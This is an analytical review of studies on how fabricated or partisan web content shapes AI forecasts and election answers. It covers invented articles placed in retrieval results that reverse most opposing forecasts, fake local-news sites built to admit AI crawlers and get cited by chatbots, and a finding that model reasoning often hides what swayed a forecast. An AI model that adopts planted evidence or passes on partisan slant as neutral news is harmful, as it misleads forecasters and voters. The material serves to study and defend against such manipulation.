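Zhang and Stadie tested five newer models: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 5. They put one invented article at the top of a list of five passages. This reversed 82% of the share-price forecasts that had opposed the article (pooled across GPT, Gemini and GLM) and 74% of those about sports, politics and economic data (pooled across all the models except Claude). Simply rerunning the share-price questions reversed 17%. The newer models were evidently susceptible too, but these figures are not directly comparable with the 56% for standard Qwen, because Qwen's search had to find the article first.

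The effect varied by subject. The article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts on politics, 83% on economic data and 51% on sports. The effect was also weaker for forecasts further ahead. The article reversed 72% of share-price forecasts for the next seven days and 54% for the next thirty, which is consistent with the weaker effect on Metaculus questions.

As a control, Zhang and Stadie put a genuine article in the same position. It changed 22% of decisions about shares and 17% of those on the other subjects, compared with 64% and 52% for the invented article. They attribute the difference to the invented claim. But the invented articles reported major events that bore directly on the question, while the genuine ones were recent news that the system had not retrieved. A true report of an equally important event might have changed as many decisions. When asked about one passage at a time, the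 models labeled 98% of the invented articles as fabricated, but also 46% of the genuine passages, so they could not reliably tell the two kinds apart.

Zhang and Stadie also rebuilt the AIA Forecaster from its published description. It searched many times and found the invented article in 88% of runs on share prices, compared with 17% for a system that searched once. Each archive held fewer than 5,000 passages, so one article would be harder to find on the open web. The forecaster's agents also read more real news, so the invented article made up about one passage in 22. When the researchers made sure the article was in the input, it reversed 54% of opposing forecasts from this system and 80% from single-search systems using the same three models. With Grok 4.20, the figures were 96% and 97%, so more real news does not protect every model.

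On the share-price questions, the models predicted the right direction 48% of the time without the invented article and 52% with it. Accuracy rose from 46% to 86% when the article pointed the right way and fell from 50% to 15% when it pointed the wrong way. Average accuracy changed little because the articles were right about half the time, so the gains and losses nearly canceled.

Adding two invented articles that supported opposite directions almost doubled the size of the typical forecast instead of making the models more cautious. Most of the models' explanations (83%) mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged about the direction. In one example, swapping the order of the two articles changed the predicted five-day return on Texas Instruments shares from +4.0% to −6.5%.

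Training a model specifically for forecasting does not seem to prevent the problem either. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way one misleading article on each of 489 questions. The model adopted the misleading evidence and openly cited it on 81% of the questions, and mentioned it but did not adopt it on about 15%. *The Facade of Truth* (2026), which tested models' factual beliefs rather than their forecasts, found that greater size and stronger reasoning could make models more susceptible to fabricated evidence. It suggests that such models are better at building on whatever they are given.

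Real articles had a less visible influence. When Sarfati and colleagues removed one real article at a time, the forecast moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. Some of these shifts are probably noise, since standard Qwen's forecasts differed by 0.06 on average between identical runs. In 107 of the 460 cases, the model's written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, so a reader could not have told from it that the article mattered.

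## Partisan sources in chatbot answers to voters in Japan and the United States

Parties and their supporters publish a lot of material that reads like news, and a chatbot that searches the web can retrieve it alongside ordinary journalism. Researchers and reporters looked for such material in chatbots' answers during two 2026 elections, Japan's general election in February and the American midterms in November. Unlike the one-sided articles that Lu and Zhang invented, these were real pages that any voter's chatbot could find.

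A partisan source can appear in a chatbot's answer without affecting it much. For example, the chatbot may cite a candidate's website only for the date of a rally. But it may also repeat the site's slant, such as by describing the candidate's housing plan in the campaign's terms, or recommend the candidate because of what it read. Citations show only which sources the chatbot used. A researcher has to compare the answer with those sources to show that it repeated their slant, and needs to know what the same chatbot recommends without a source to show that the source changed the recommendation.

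### Voting advice for invented voters in Japan

Japan fills part of its lower house by proportional representation, in which people vote for a party instead of a person. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models which of 11 parties an invented voter should choose. Each voter was a man or a woman, lived in a city or the countryside, and came from one of 11 regions. Some voters stated no political opinion, and the others took either the left-leaning or the right-leaning position on one of 12 issues, which gives 25 options for opinion and 2 × 2 × 11 × 25 = 1,100 voters. The researchers submitted every voter to four models on each of the seven days up to the election, and to a fifth model on five of those days, making 36,300 queries in total.

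The models were GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, one that searched only the web and one that also searched the social network X. The prompt, in Japanese, told the model to search, check the latest news coverage, and write the name of one party on the first line. If the voter had an opinion, the prompt presented it as the policy that mattered most to them. On nuclear power, for example, the left-leaning voter said Japan must not forget the Fukushima accident and should switch quickly to renewable energy.

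When voters stated no opinion, the models did not generally favor the left. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party 41 to 50% of the time. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini refused to name a party in more than half of these cases. The Communist Party's share was between 0 and 7% in every model.

The chatbots recommended the Communist Party much more often when voters stated left-leaning opinions. The table gives the increase in the party's share of recommendations, in percentage points, compared with voters who stated no opinion.

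| Voter's opinion | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok (web) | Grok (web and X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | +34 | +85 | +88 | +98 | +100 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | +57 | +67 | +85 | +91 | +92 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +54 | +66 | +37 | +97 | +98 |
| Move away from nuclear power | +75 | +28 | +32 | +91 | +67 |
| Cooperate with China | +1 | +60 | +42 | 0 | +1 |
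| Accept more foreign workers | +1 | −7 | +6 | −1 | 0 |
| Average of all 12 left-leaning opinions | +29 | +53 | +48 | +60 | +59 |

All five models moved in the same direction, but by different amounts. GPT-4o Mini still recommended another party to about seven in ten left-leaning voters. The effect also depended on the issue, and support for foreign workers hardly helped the Communists.

Agreement on policy does not explain why the chatbots recommended the Communist Party so often. Miyazaki and Hall looked up the parties' positions in a newspaper questionnaire and a comparison of manifestos. Wherever the Communist Party took the left-leaning position, at least one other party did too, usually the Social Democrats and often the newer party Reiwa Shinsengumi. On China, the Communist Party answered "neither", while the Social Democrats were among the parties most in favor of closer ties. Yet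 GPT-5 Mini and Gemini recommended the Communists to many of the voters who wanted cooperation with China.

Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, an essay in his newsletter Free Systems, that a model that simply matched voters to the closest party would spread its recommendations among these parties. That does not follow, because a model that can name only one of three equally close parties may break the tie the same way every time. The Communist Party dates from 1922 and Reiwa from 2019, so models were probably trained on far more text about the Communists and associate them more strongly with old disputes such as the one over the constitution. A slight preference of this kind could produce nearly unanimous recommendations.

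### Open party pages and blocked newspapers

Miyazaki and Hall propose a different explanation, based on which content the models can access. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, which collect web pages automatically, to skip certain pages. The file works only if the crawler's operator respects it. In 2025, the association of Japanese newspaper publishers called on AI companies to respect these files and noted that the major newspapers already had such restrictions. According to Free Systems, two of those newspapers, Asahi and Nikkei, have also sued the AI search company Perplexity for $14.9 million each.

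The Communist Party, by contrast, publishes its newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* ("Red Flag"), on a website that anyone can read. Its articles look like those of an ordinary newspaper. For example, when Donald Trump endorsed Japan's prime minister two days before the election, *Akahata* covered the endorsement in the same format as Nikkei and the broadcaster TV Asahi. Miyazaki and Hall suggest that the models use the party's newspaper because it is openly available, often treat it as independent journalism, and therefore favor the party.

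The party's website was the second most cited site for GPT-5 Mini and for the version of Grok that searched only the web, and the third most cited for the version that also searched X. Party websites as a group were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, compared with 13% for national newspapers.

Grok's citations fit the explanation less well. National newspapers were the main type of source in 48% of the web-only version's answers, and it cited Nikkei, one of the newspapers suing Perplexity, more than any other site. Whatever restrictions Nikkei had in place, its pages still reached the model in some form. Grok also favored the Communists more strongly than GPT-5 Mini did, although it relied far less on party websites. Miyazaki and Hall acknowledge that the citations do not explain the differences between models. They also say that newspaper sources would be lost if AI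 companies complied broadly with the restrictions, a more cautious claim than the one in their abstract.

Citations also don't show whether a source influenced a recommendation. A model may choose the Communist Party first and then link to the party's website to support that choice, just as it would link to the Liberal Democrats' website after choosing them. GPT-4o Mini included links in only 38% of its answers and Gemini in only 0.1%, so citations can't show which sources Gemini used when it recommended the Communists.

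To test whether the models mistake party pages for journalism, the researchers separately gave them 30 web addresses. The addresses were for seven newspapers, six television networks, the news pages of all eleven parties, and six decoys, including a magazine, a university and a pop group. Four models labeled each address as news media or public relations, 100 times with web search and 100 times without, with the addresses in a different order each time.

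The models identified the newspapers and broadcasters almost perfectly. Hall's essay says that the models frequently classified the Communist Party's site as independent journalism, but the published percentages make this hard to accept as a general statement. A model chose "news media" more than half the time in only two of the 44 combinations of four models and eleven party pages. The average rate across all 44 was about 6%, with or without search. The highest rate, for one model on one page, was 91% without search and 95% with it. At least two of the four models therefore classified every party page, including *Akahata*'s, as public relations in most trials.

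Miyazaki and Hall point out that "news media" isn't clearly the wrong answer for *Akahata*, because it is a newspaper as well as a party organ. The test also has the models classify the source, which they may not do when giving advice. A model could label the page as party material when asked and still rely on it when choosing a party to recommend. In the Chinese headline experiment, models identified loaded wording but still gave higher severity ratings because of it.

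### The Japanese test without web search

If retrieved pages cause the models' preference for the Communists, that preference should weaken when the models cannot search. Miyazaki and Hall tested this on March 11, a month after the election, by giving the same 1,100 voters to four of the models with search on and off. Without search, the preference remained in all four models, but it was substantially weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini and as strong or slightly stronger in GPT-4o Mini and Grok.

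The researchers also tested four larger models that were new at the time, with 100 voters per condition. In GPT-5.4, left-leaning opinions raised the Communist share by 56 percentage points with search and 60 without. The figures were 46 and 40 for Grok 4.20, and 43 and 42 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 96 of the 100 prompts without search, so it provides no useful comparison.

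The samples are small. Only four of the 100 voters stated no opinion, so each increase is measured from a baseline of four answers. By March, the models with search could also read the election results. Grok 4.20 appeared in February and may have learned about the election in training. None of this explains why three models from different companies favored the Communists about equally with and without search.

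So for those three models, the web pages retrieved at the time of the question can't be the main cause. The paper's supplement similarly calls the pattern "a structural feature of these models". That is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract, which attributes the pattern to the information environment, or with *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*, a summary from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research center (APARC), which attributes the results to the sources models can access.

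The explanation could still be partly right. *Akahata*'s open pages may have influenced the models through their training data. Search may also have added to the preference in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the preference was much stronger with search on. Opening newspapers to search tools could therefore help with those two models but would do little for GPT-5.4.

The clearest evidence that sources can change a recommendation comes from two versions of Grok that use the same underlying model. Adding X to the search lowered the Communist Party's overall share by only 1.0 percentage point and raised Reiwa's by 1.9, but the differences were much larger on single issues. Opposition to nuclear power raised the Communist share by 91 points when Grok searched only the web and by 67 when it also searched X. Support for letting married couples keep separate surnames raised it by 28 points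 with the web alone and by 46 with X added. Each figure is based on about 300 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

Researchers had often associated X with right-wing content in the United States, but in Japan it moved the recommendations slightly to the left. The comparison doesn't show which posts had this effect, or whether they were slanted. An experiment that removed only the Communist Party's pages from the search results would show how much those pages contribute.

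### What five models read about the Senate races

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, a US study, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) examined chatbots' sources rather than their recommendations. On each of the 18 days before the midterms, they asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They collected over 15,750 answers, about five per model for each race each day.

Most pairs of models given the same question on the same day shared fewer than a tenth of their sources. About a quarter of the pages GPT cited were on government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth were on the candidates' own sites. More than half of Claude's citations were to news, and it almost never cited governments or campaigns. Among news outlets, GPT cited the Associated Press most, Claude cited Yahoo, Gemini cited the public broadcaster PBS, and Grok cited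 *The New York Times*.

The models may have read the same news even when few of their links overlap. Yahoo republishes articles from many other organizations, so Claude and GPT could read the same agency report at two addresses, which would not count as a shared link. A single model can also find different pages each time it searches, so some of the variation may not come from differences between models. Comparing the overlap between models with the overlap between repeated answers from one model would separate this search-to-search variation from differences between models.

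Some models cited the prediction market Kalshi more often than any website that averages polls. A poll average estimates each candidate's share of the vote, while a market price estimates their chance of winning. If a candidate leads by three points in the polls, the market price might imply a 70% chance of winning, and a voter who mistakes that for a share of the vote would think the race was far less close than it is. Le found that political prices tend to overstate the chances of unlikely winners, so a chatbot that repeats those prices will tend to do the same.

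The audit shows which sources the models cited, but not that their answers repeated any source's slant. Because the models were not comparing sets of sources, it also can't show whether other sources would have changed their advice. Slant is most likely where GPT used campaign websites, because a candidate's own site will leave out whatever might put voters off. But linking to that site is also the obvious way to tell a voter what the candidate promises.

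In a case described by Free Systems, Hall asked GPT-5.4 how to vote in a Florida congressional election. The model declined to recommend anyone, explained how the election worked, and offered to compare the candidates' positions with his own. Its comparison repeated what candidates said about themselves without checking their voting records or whether economists had assessed their plans. If a candidate claimed to care about affordability, for example, the model passed the claim on. A chatbot can therefore repeat a campaign's slant even while avoiding a recommendation. This was a single conversation, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

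### Political sites posing as local newspapers

Unlike campaign websites, which make their purpose obvious, some partisan websites pose as independent local newspapers. Critics call these sites "pink slime". The ratings company NewsGuard tested how often chatbots cite them, and two of its analysts described the results in the magazine *Politico* in September 2026. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their article at length.

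NewsGuard chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and wrote questions about candidates and issues that these sites had recently covered. It put the questions to seven chatbots and collected 24 answers from each, for a total of 168. Of these, 81 (48.2%) cited at least one of the sites.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 24 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
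| Perplexity | 13 of 24 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 of 24 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 of 24 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 of 24 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 of 24 | 29.2% |

Most of the ranking is uncertain because there were so few questions. Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from a single set of questions.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard's analysts note that the left-leaning sites published far more often, which gives a search more pages to find, so the gap need not reflect a preference for the left. A fairer test of preference would use equal numbers of articles from each side on the same races.

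Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a source was partisan. In 7.7% of them, partisan sites were the only sources cited in the text, although others were listed at the end. The sites could have shaped those answers, but the published results don't compare the sites' content with the chatbots' answers, so they don't show whether the answers repeated the sites' slant.

Readers often can't tell from a partisan news site's name who publishes it. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives two examples from the Senate race in Alaska. American Independent Media published *The Alaska Independent*, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, published *The Alaska Navigator*. Local reporters identified both publishers. Even when a chatbot accurately cites either site by name, the voter doesn't learn who publishes it, which is what they would most want to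 know.

Novaknown also points out that NewsGuard has a financial interest in the problem, because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The counts may still be right, but this is a reason to want an independent repeat of the audit, especially since NewsGuard chose both the sites and the questions.

NPR, the American public broadcaster, ran its own test in October with different sites. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a close race for the House of Representatives. One of them, the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, presented itself as a source of reporting on southwest Michigan. All 16 of its stories were about Sean McCann, the Democratic candidate. The ten sites belonged to a group of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight had identified, most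 of which promoted Democrats.

NPR could not find out who ran the 37 sites posing as local news. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that someone set up all 37 on September 15 and registered all but one within eight minutes. The Democrats' House campaign committee denied involvement.

The operators evidently wanted chatbots to read the sites. Each site explicitly admitted a long list of AI crawlers and had a plain-text file listing its articles for language models, which most websites don't have. Many of the articles were written as questions and answers. Japan's newspapers, by contrast, had tried to keep crawlers out. If independent outlets block crawlers while partisan ones admit them, partisan articles will make up a larger share of what a chatbot can find, even if nobody writes anything new.

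NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's ordinary search on October 22 and 23. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half. Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. Neither the first page of Google's search results nor the AI summary above them included the network's sites.

Gemini avoided the sites in this test, but in the NewsGuard audit it cited partisan sites in 10 of 24 answers. One likely reason for the difference is that Google had already acted against the network. At least one of the sites had appeared on Google's first page of results in early October, above the election reference site Ballotpedia, and Google told NPR that it had detected a violation of its policies and taken "swift action". Gemini may have avoided the sites because Google had acted against these particular pages, not because it was better at recognizing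 disguised advertising, in which case it could still cite a new network until Google noticed it.

NPR's test also comes closer than NewsGuard's to showing that a source affected the content of an answer. When asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to the *Beacon*. The site was meant to create that impression, but the claim could also be true, since a candidate promoted by an overeager supporter's website may still have a detailed plan. Deciding whether ChatGPT repeated slant would require comparing all the candidates' plans.

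After OpenAI responded to NPR's findings, the outlet asked ChatGPT one question five more times. Bot Mutiny reports that all five answers cited the *Beacon*, but only some described McCann's plan as the most detailed. Counting citations would therefore not show that the answers gave voters different impressions, because some included the site's favorable message and others did not.

NPR's test can't show whether the network's sites changed a recommendation, because NPR did not ask ChatGPT which candidate to support or compare its answers with and without the network's pages. Neither NPR nor NewsGuard measured whether voters believed the answers.

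### How the question affects what the search finds

NewsGuard took its questions from the partisan sites' recent coverage, so at least one page on each subject was likely to be available, and few other outlets may have covered some of the subjects. The 48.2% is therefore an estimate of how often chatbots cite these sites when a voter asks about something the sites have written about. The share for all election questions is probably much lower. When Miyazaki and Thompson asked a general question about each Senate race, the models relied most on large, well-known organizations.

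The subject of the question matters as well as its wording, because Senate races receive much more coverage than local ones. NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates whom the *Wolverine State Report* had covered, and ChatGPT cited that site every time. A network that published 16 pages about a candidate would account for less than 1% of what a search could find if 2,000 other pages discussed the same person, but 80% if only four did. In the second case, rewording the question would hardly help.

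Where more material exists, the wording of a question can favor a particular source. A question about who "cares about affordability" favors statements of concern, and candidates and their supporters publish many of these. A question about how candidates had voted on housing costs would be more likely to lead to legislative records. The network's question-and-answer format may also have helped its articles match voters' questions closely. Lu and Zhang's relevance filter rated invented articles well above real ones for much the same reason.

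Each model also writes its own search queries from the voter's question. In Miyazaki and Thompson's audit, all the models received identical questions, but Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on positions. Grok looked up the candidates, the issues and how to vote. One model would therefore steer a voter who asked a general question toward the state of the race, and another toward the candidates' positions, before either model had read an article.

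Unlike these, the Japanese prompts stated the voter's opinion, which could affect the search directly. The left-leaning opinion on the constitution, for example, includes the phrase "peace constitution" and a call to protect Article 9, the clause that renounces war. If the Communist Party uses those phrases more than its rivals do, a search that includes them will tend to return its pages. Wording could still explain why the models agreed, though Miyazaki and Hall note that it can't explain why they differed, since they all received the same prompts.

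None of these studies changed only the wording of a question and compared the sources, so the size of wording's effect is unknown. The Japanese data could provide a first estimate. Miyazaki and Hall count citations across all voters together, but their published data would let anyone count them separately for left-leaning and right-leaning opinions. If the Communist Party's website appears mostly after left-leaning opinions, the voter's own words, or the party the model would have named before searching, probably led the search there. If it appears equally often after both, its prominence would have more to do with how easily search tools can read it.

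## How far people adopt a slanted AI answer

A biased AI forecast does less harm if the person who receives it mostly keeps to their own estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how far people move by having participants make a forecast, see some advice, and then make a final forecast. When the advice came from a personal AI, the final forecast was roughly 45% the person's first estimate and 55% the advice. Participants also gave 55% weight to a human expert's advice, and they gave 65% to advice from what the researchers call enterprise AI.

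These figures are rough. The confidence interval for personal AI runs from 36% to 70%, and another measure, which averages over participants, gives 41%. An average of 55% could also come from a mix of people who copy the advice and people who ignore it.

### A forecasting assistant designed to be bad

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, gave some forecasters a deliberately flawed AI assistant. Their 991 participants answered six numerical questions in November 2023, such as how many refugees and migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe in December. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to follow the habits of superforecasters. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that the researchers had told not to forecast. None of the assistants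 could search the web, so retrieved news played no part.

The researchers asked the overconfident assistant for its own forecasts, which were too high on all six questions, by 13% to 471%. Its users still had smaller errors than the control group. The table gives errors in multiples of the control group's standard deviation on each question.

| Group | Mean error, six questions | Mean error without Bitcoin | Median without Bitcoin |
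|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful assistant | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident assistant | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, the careful assistant reduced the mean error by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that could be due to chance. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, strongly affected this result. Many people seem to have confused that figure with the price of a bitcoin and answered far too low, so an assistant that encouraged high answers helped them. Without that question, the reductions were 41% for the careful assistant and 29% for the overconfident one. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude it only after seeing the data.

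The last column suggests that the bad advice at least partly misled people. A few wild guesses can greatly raise a mean but hardly affect a median. The overconfident assistant probably lowered the mean by preventing some wild guesses, but raised the median by drawing the typical forecaster away from the right answer. That would matter for crowd forecasts, which often use the median. With the Bitcoin question included, however, the group with the overconfident assistant had the best median, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion about crowds.

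Because the experiment had no group without an assistant, it can't rule out that the overconfident model was worse than no assistant. The published errors also don't include direction, so they can't show whether people's forecasts were too high, as the assistant's were.

How often people catch an AI's mistakes varies across studies of other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on items the model had right but did not rise significantly on items it had wrong, where they adopted its incorrect answer more often than not. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed legal default judgments with an AI's help caught most of its mistakes. Legal reviewers can presumably check the AI's recommendation against the case file, whereas readers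 of a forecast about a besieged town have nothing comparable to check it against until the outcome is known.

### Opinions after slanted summaries and conversations

Most experiments with slanted AI text measure opinions instead of forecasts. The one closest to slant in this report's sense is in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026). In that experiment, 1,912 Americans read factually accurate summaries of two historical events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

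Average opinion, where higher scores are more liberal, was 3.47 after people read Wikipedia, 3.57 after GPT-4o's default summaries, 3.67 after its liberal summaries and 3.36 after its conservative ones. The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by about the same amount, while the conservative summaries significantly moved only conservatives. Wikipedia is a comparison text, not a neutral standard, so the 0.1-point difference shows only that the default summaries led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia did. The 0.31-point difference between the liberal and conservative summaries is better evidence that slant can change opinions without false statements.

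AI summaries on search results pages had a similar effect. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four debated health issues. Some pages had a summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had none. Each kind of summary moved attitudes toward its side by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only the summaries of harms also significantly changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about an issue or trusted AI more. Readers who got a summary had more information than the control group, so part of each shift may have been justified.

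Conversations with a slanted AI can change decisions as well as attitudes. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans play a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Participants made a first plan, discussed it with a version of GPT-3.5, and then revised it. Democrats who talked with a version given conservative instructions moved 8.4% of the budget from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked with a liberal version moved 8.4% the other way. The changes did not differ significantly in every category from those of the group that talked with a neutral model.

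The biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different aspects of the budget. For example, the conservative model's responses focused on citizens' safety, and the liberal model's on a more equitable society. News is also commonly slanted by emphasis, but these models were instructed to take a side, whereas a search tool can retrieve slanted articles without any such instruction.

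He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two versions of a GPT-5.1 chatbot, one that could search only left-leaning outlets and another only right-leaning ones. Across two experiments, 705 Americans rated how much they trusted political headlines, checked them with a chatbot, and rated them again. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's. The mismatch mattered only for true headlines that were distant from the user's politics, where trust rose less if the user also saw the chatbot as distant.

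People also changed their ratings when the chatbot's verdict was wrong or inconclusive. But the two chatbots differed in their instructions as well as their sources. One had a left-leaning persona and the other a right-leaning one, so the experiment can't show how much the retrieved articles contributed.

### Noticing bias, and warnings about it

In an experiment by Fisher and colleagues, about 54% of the people who talked with a biased model recognized its bias, and the model influenced them about as much as it influenced those who did not. People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in a few comparisons. Both results are weak evidence because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign who noticed the bias or knew about AI.

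In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) randomly assigned warnings that ChatGPT was politically biased. ChatGPT then tried to talk 2,144 participants out of an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, among people who had first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing party and seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. The share who completely reversed their view was 22% with the warning and 34% without it. People who had read the warning also wrote more and argued more.

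In this case, the warning left people further from the expert view, because ChatGPT's answer supported that view. A warning about a model's politics reduces the model's influence whether or not the answer is slanted. It could therefore protect readers from a biased forecast but also lead them to discount a good one.

Another approach is to hide the AI's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways to help people check facts on items where the AI was unsure. When people saw the evidence and search results without the AI's verdict, their accuracy rose from 61.5% to 79.3% on items the AI had judged correctly and did not fall on items it had judged wrongly. Showing the verdict or an explanation helped more when the AI was right but did more harm when it was wrong. With slanted news, however, the evidence itself may be the problem, and this method still shows people that evidence.

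### Chatbots compared with search engines

Ordinary chatbots appear to inform people about as well as search engines do. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared the two in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They surveyed British adults after the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. They then ran experiments with 2,858 other people. In the main one, 1,147 participants rated true and false statements about four topics, including immigration and climate change, researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

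Doing research increased participants' belief in true statements and reduced their belief in false ones. The study measured this gain at 0.26 overall, with a difference of only 0.02 between the chatbot and search groups (interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users also finished about two minutes sooner. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, similarly found that Americans who researched crime rates or vaccine safety learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google.

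The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that concerns about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated. That is reasonable for false beliefs, but a test of knowledge can miss slant, because a voter who hears only true statements in favor of one candidate will do better on it. The result therefore does not settle whether the partisan sites that chatbots cited in the American midterms affected anyone's vote.

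Luettgau and colleagues also measured political opinions. Research moved people toward progressive views by about the same amount whether they used chatbots or web pages. The facts may have justified this shift, or the chatbots and the web pages may have shared a slant. Comparing the two groups can't show which, because a shared slant wouldn't produce a difference between them.

In another experiment, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive had no added effect. This seems to conflict with the budget experiment, but the model argued for a randomly chosen side. If it moved some people toward a statement and others away from it, the effects could cancel in the average. The experiment also used early models, mostly without web search, so the result is weak evidence about slant in retrieved news.

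### Rewritten headlines

If slanted wording puts readers off, a language model could rewrite it. *Can AI Debias the News?* tested two kinds of rewriting on its ten MSNBC headlines. The first experiment, with 176 conservatives, replaced emotive words, so that an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became a "criticism". This did not significantly change how biased they found the headlines, and their trust in them rose by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance.

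In the second experiment, the model could reframe the whole headline. The new version said that some people viewed Trump's order as a license to discriminate, whereas the original had stated this as fact. Conservatives' trust rose by 0.37 points, and they also rated the headlines as less biased and more complete. Liberals did not react against the changes, and their trust rose by 0.16 points.

Higher trust does not mean that the readers became more accurate, since the headlines expressed opinions and the researchers did not score anyone's beliefs against a correct answer. The rewriting also changed the claim from an order permitting discrimination to some people viewing it that way. The second claim is easier to accept, so a conservative could trust the new headline more without changing their mind about the order. When other conservatives compared the two versions, they said a factual claim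 had changed in 38% of their judgments.

Trust can rise without any gain in accuracy even when the claims stay the same. Suppose a reader believes 60% of accurate headlines and 40% of misleading ones, and friendlier wording raises these figures to 70% and 50%. If half the headlines are accurate, the reader still judges 60% of them correctly. If only 30% are accurate, the share of correct judgments falls from 60% to 56%. The experiment by He and colleagues used headlines known to be true or false, so it could show whether a change in trust was right or wrong.

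### From a slanted article to a person's forecast

Slant passes through two steps, from the article to the model's answer and from the answer to the person. If the person gives the answer a weight w, their final forecast is

(1 − w) × own estimate + w × AI answer,

so slant that adds p points to the answer adds w × p points to the final forecast.

In the earlier example of the besieged town, a slanted report justified raising the forecast from 20% to 27%, but a trusting reader raised it to 43%. Suppose the trusting reader is an AI model, and a person sees only its answer. The table shows the person's final forecast in several cases. The person gives the AI's answer a weight of 55%, except in the rows with a warning. Those rows assume that a warning cuts the weight by 28%, to about 40%, because a warning cut persuasion by 28% in the experiment on economic beliefs.

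| Case | Own estimate | AI answer | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20% | 27% | 24% |
| Slanted answer | 20% | 43% | 33% |
| Half the slant removed | 20% | 35% | 28% |
| Correct answer, with warning | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Slanted answer, with warning | 20% | 43% | 29% |
| Person has read the same outlet | 43% | 43% | 43% |

Slant raises the model's forecast by 16 points and the person's by 9, a little over half as much. The warning brings the person's forecast closer to 27% when the answer is slanted but moves it further away when the answer is correct. In the third row, slant still adds 4 points, but the final forecast is almost right because those points offset the person's tendency to give good advice too little weight.

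The error falls from 16 points to 9 only if the person has an independent estimate. Someone who already reached 43% by reading the same outlet will find that the AI's answer matches theirs and keep the whole error. A second AI can have a similar effect. When people in the advice experiment saw both enterprise and personal AI, they gave the two a combined weight of 65%, so two assistants that both read the slanted report would bring the person to 35%.

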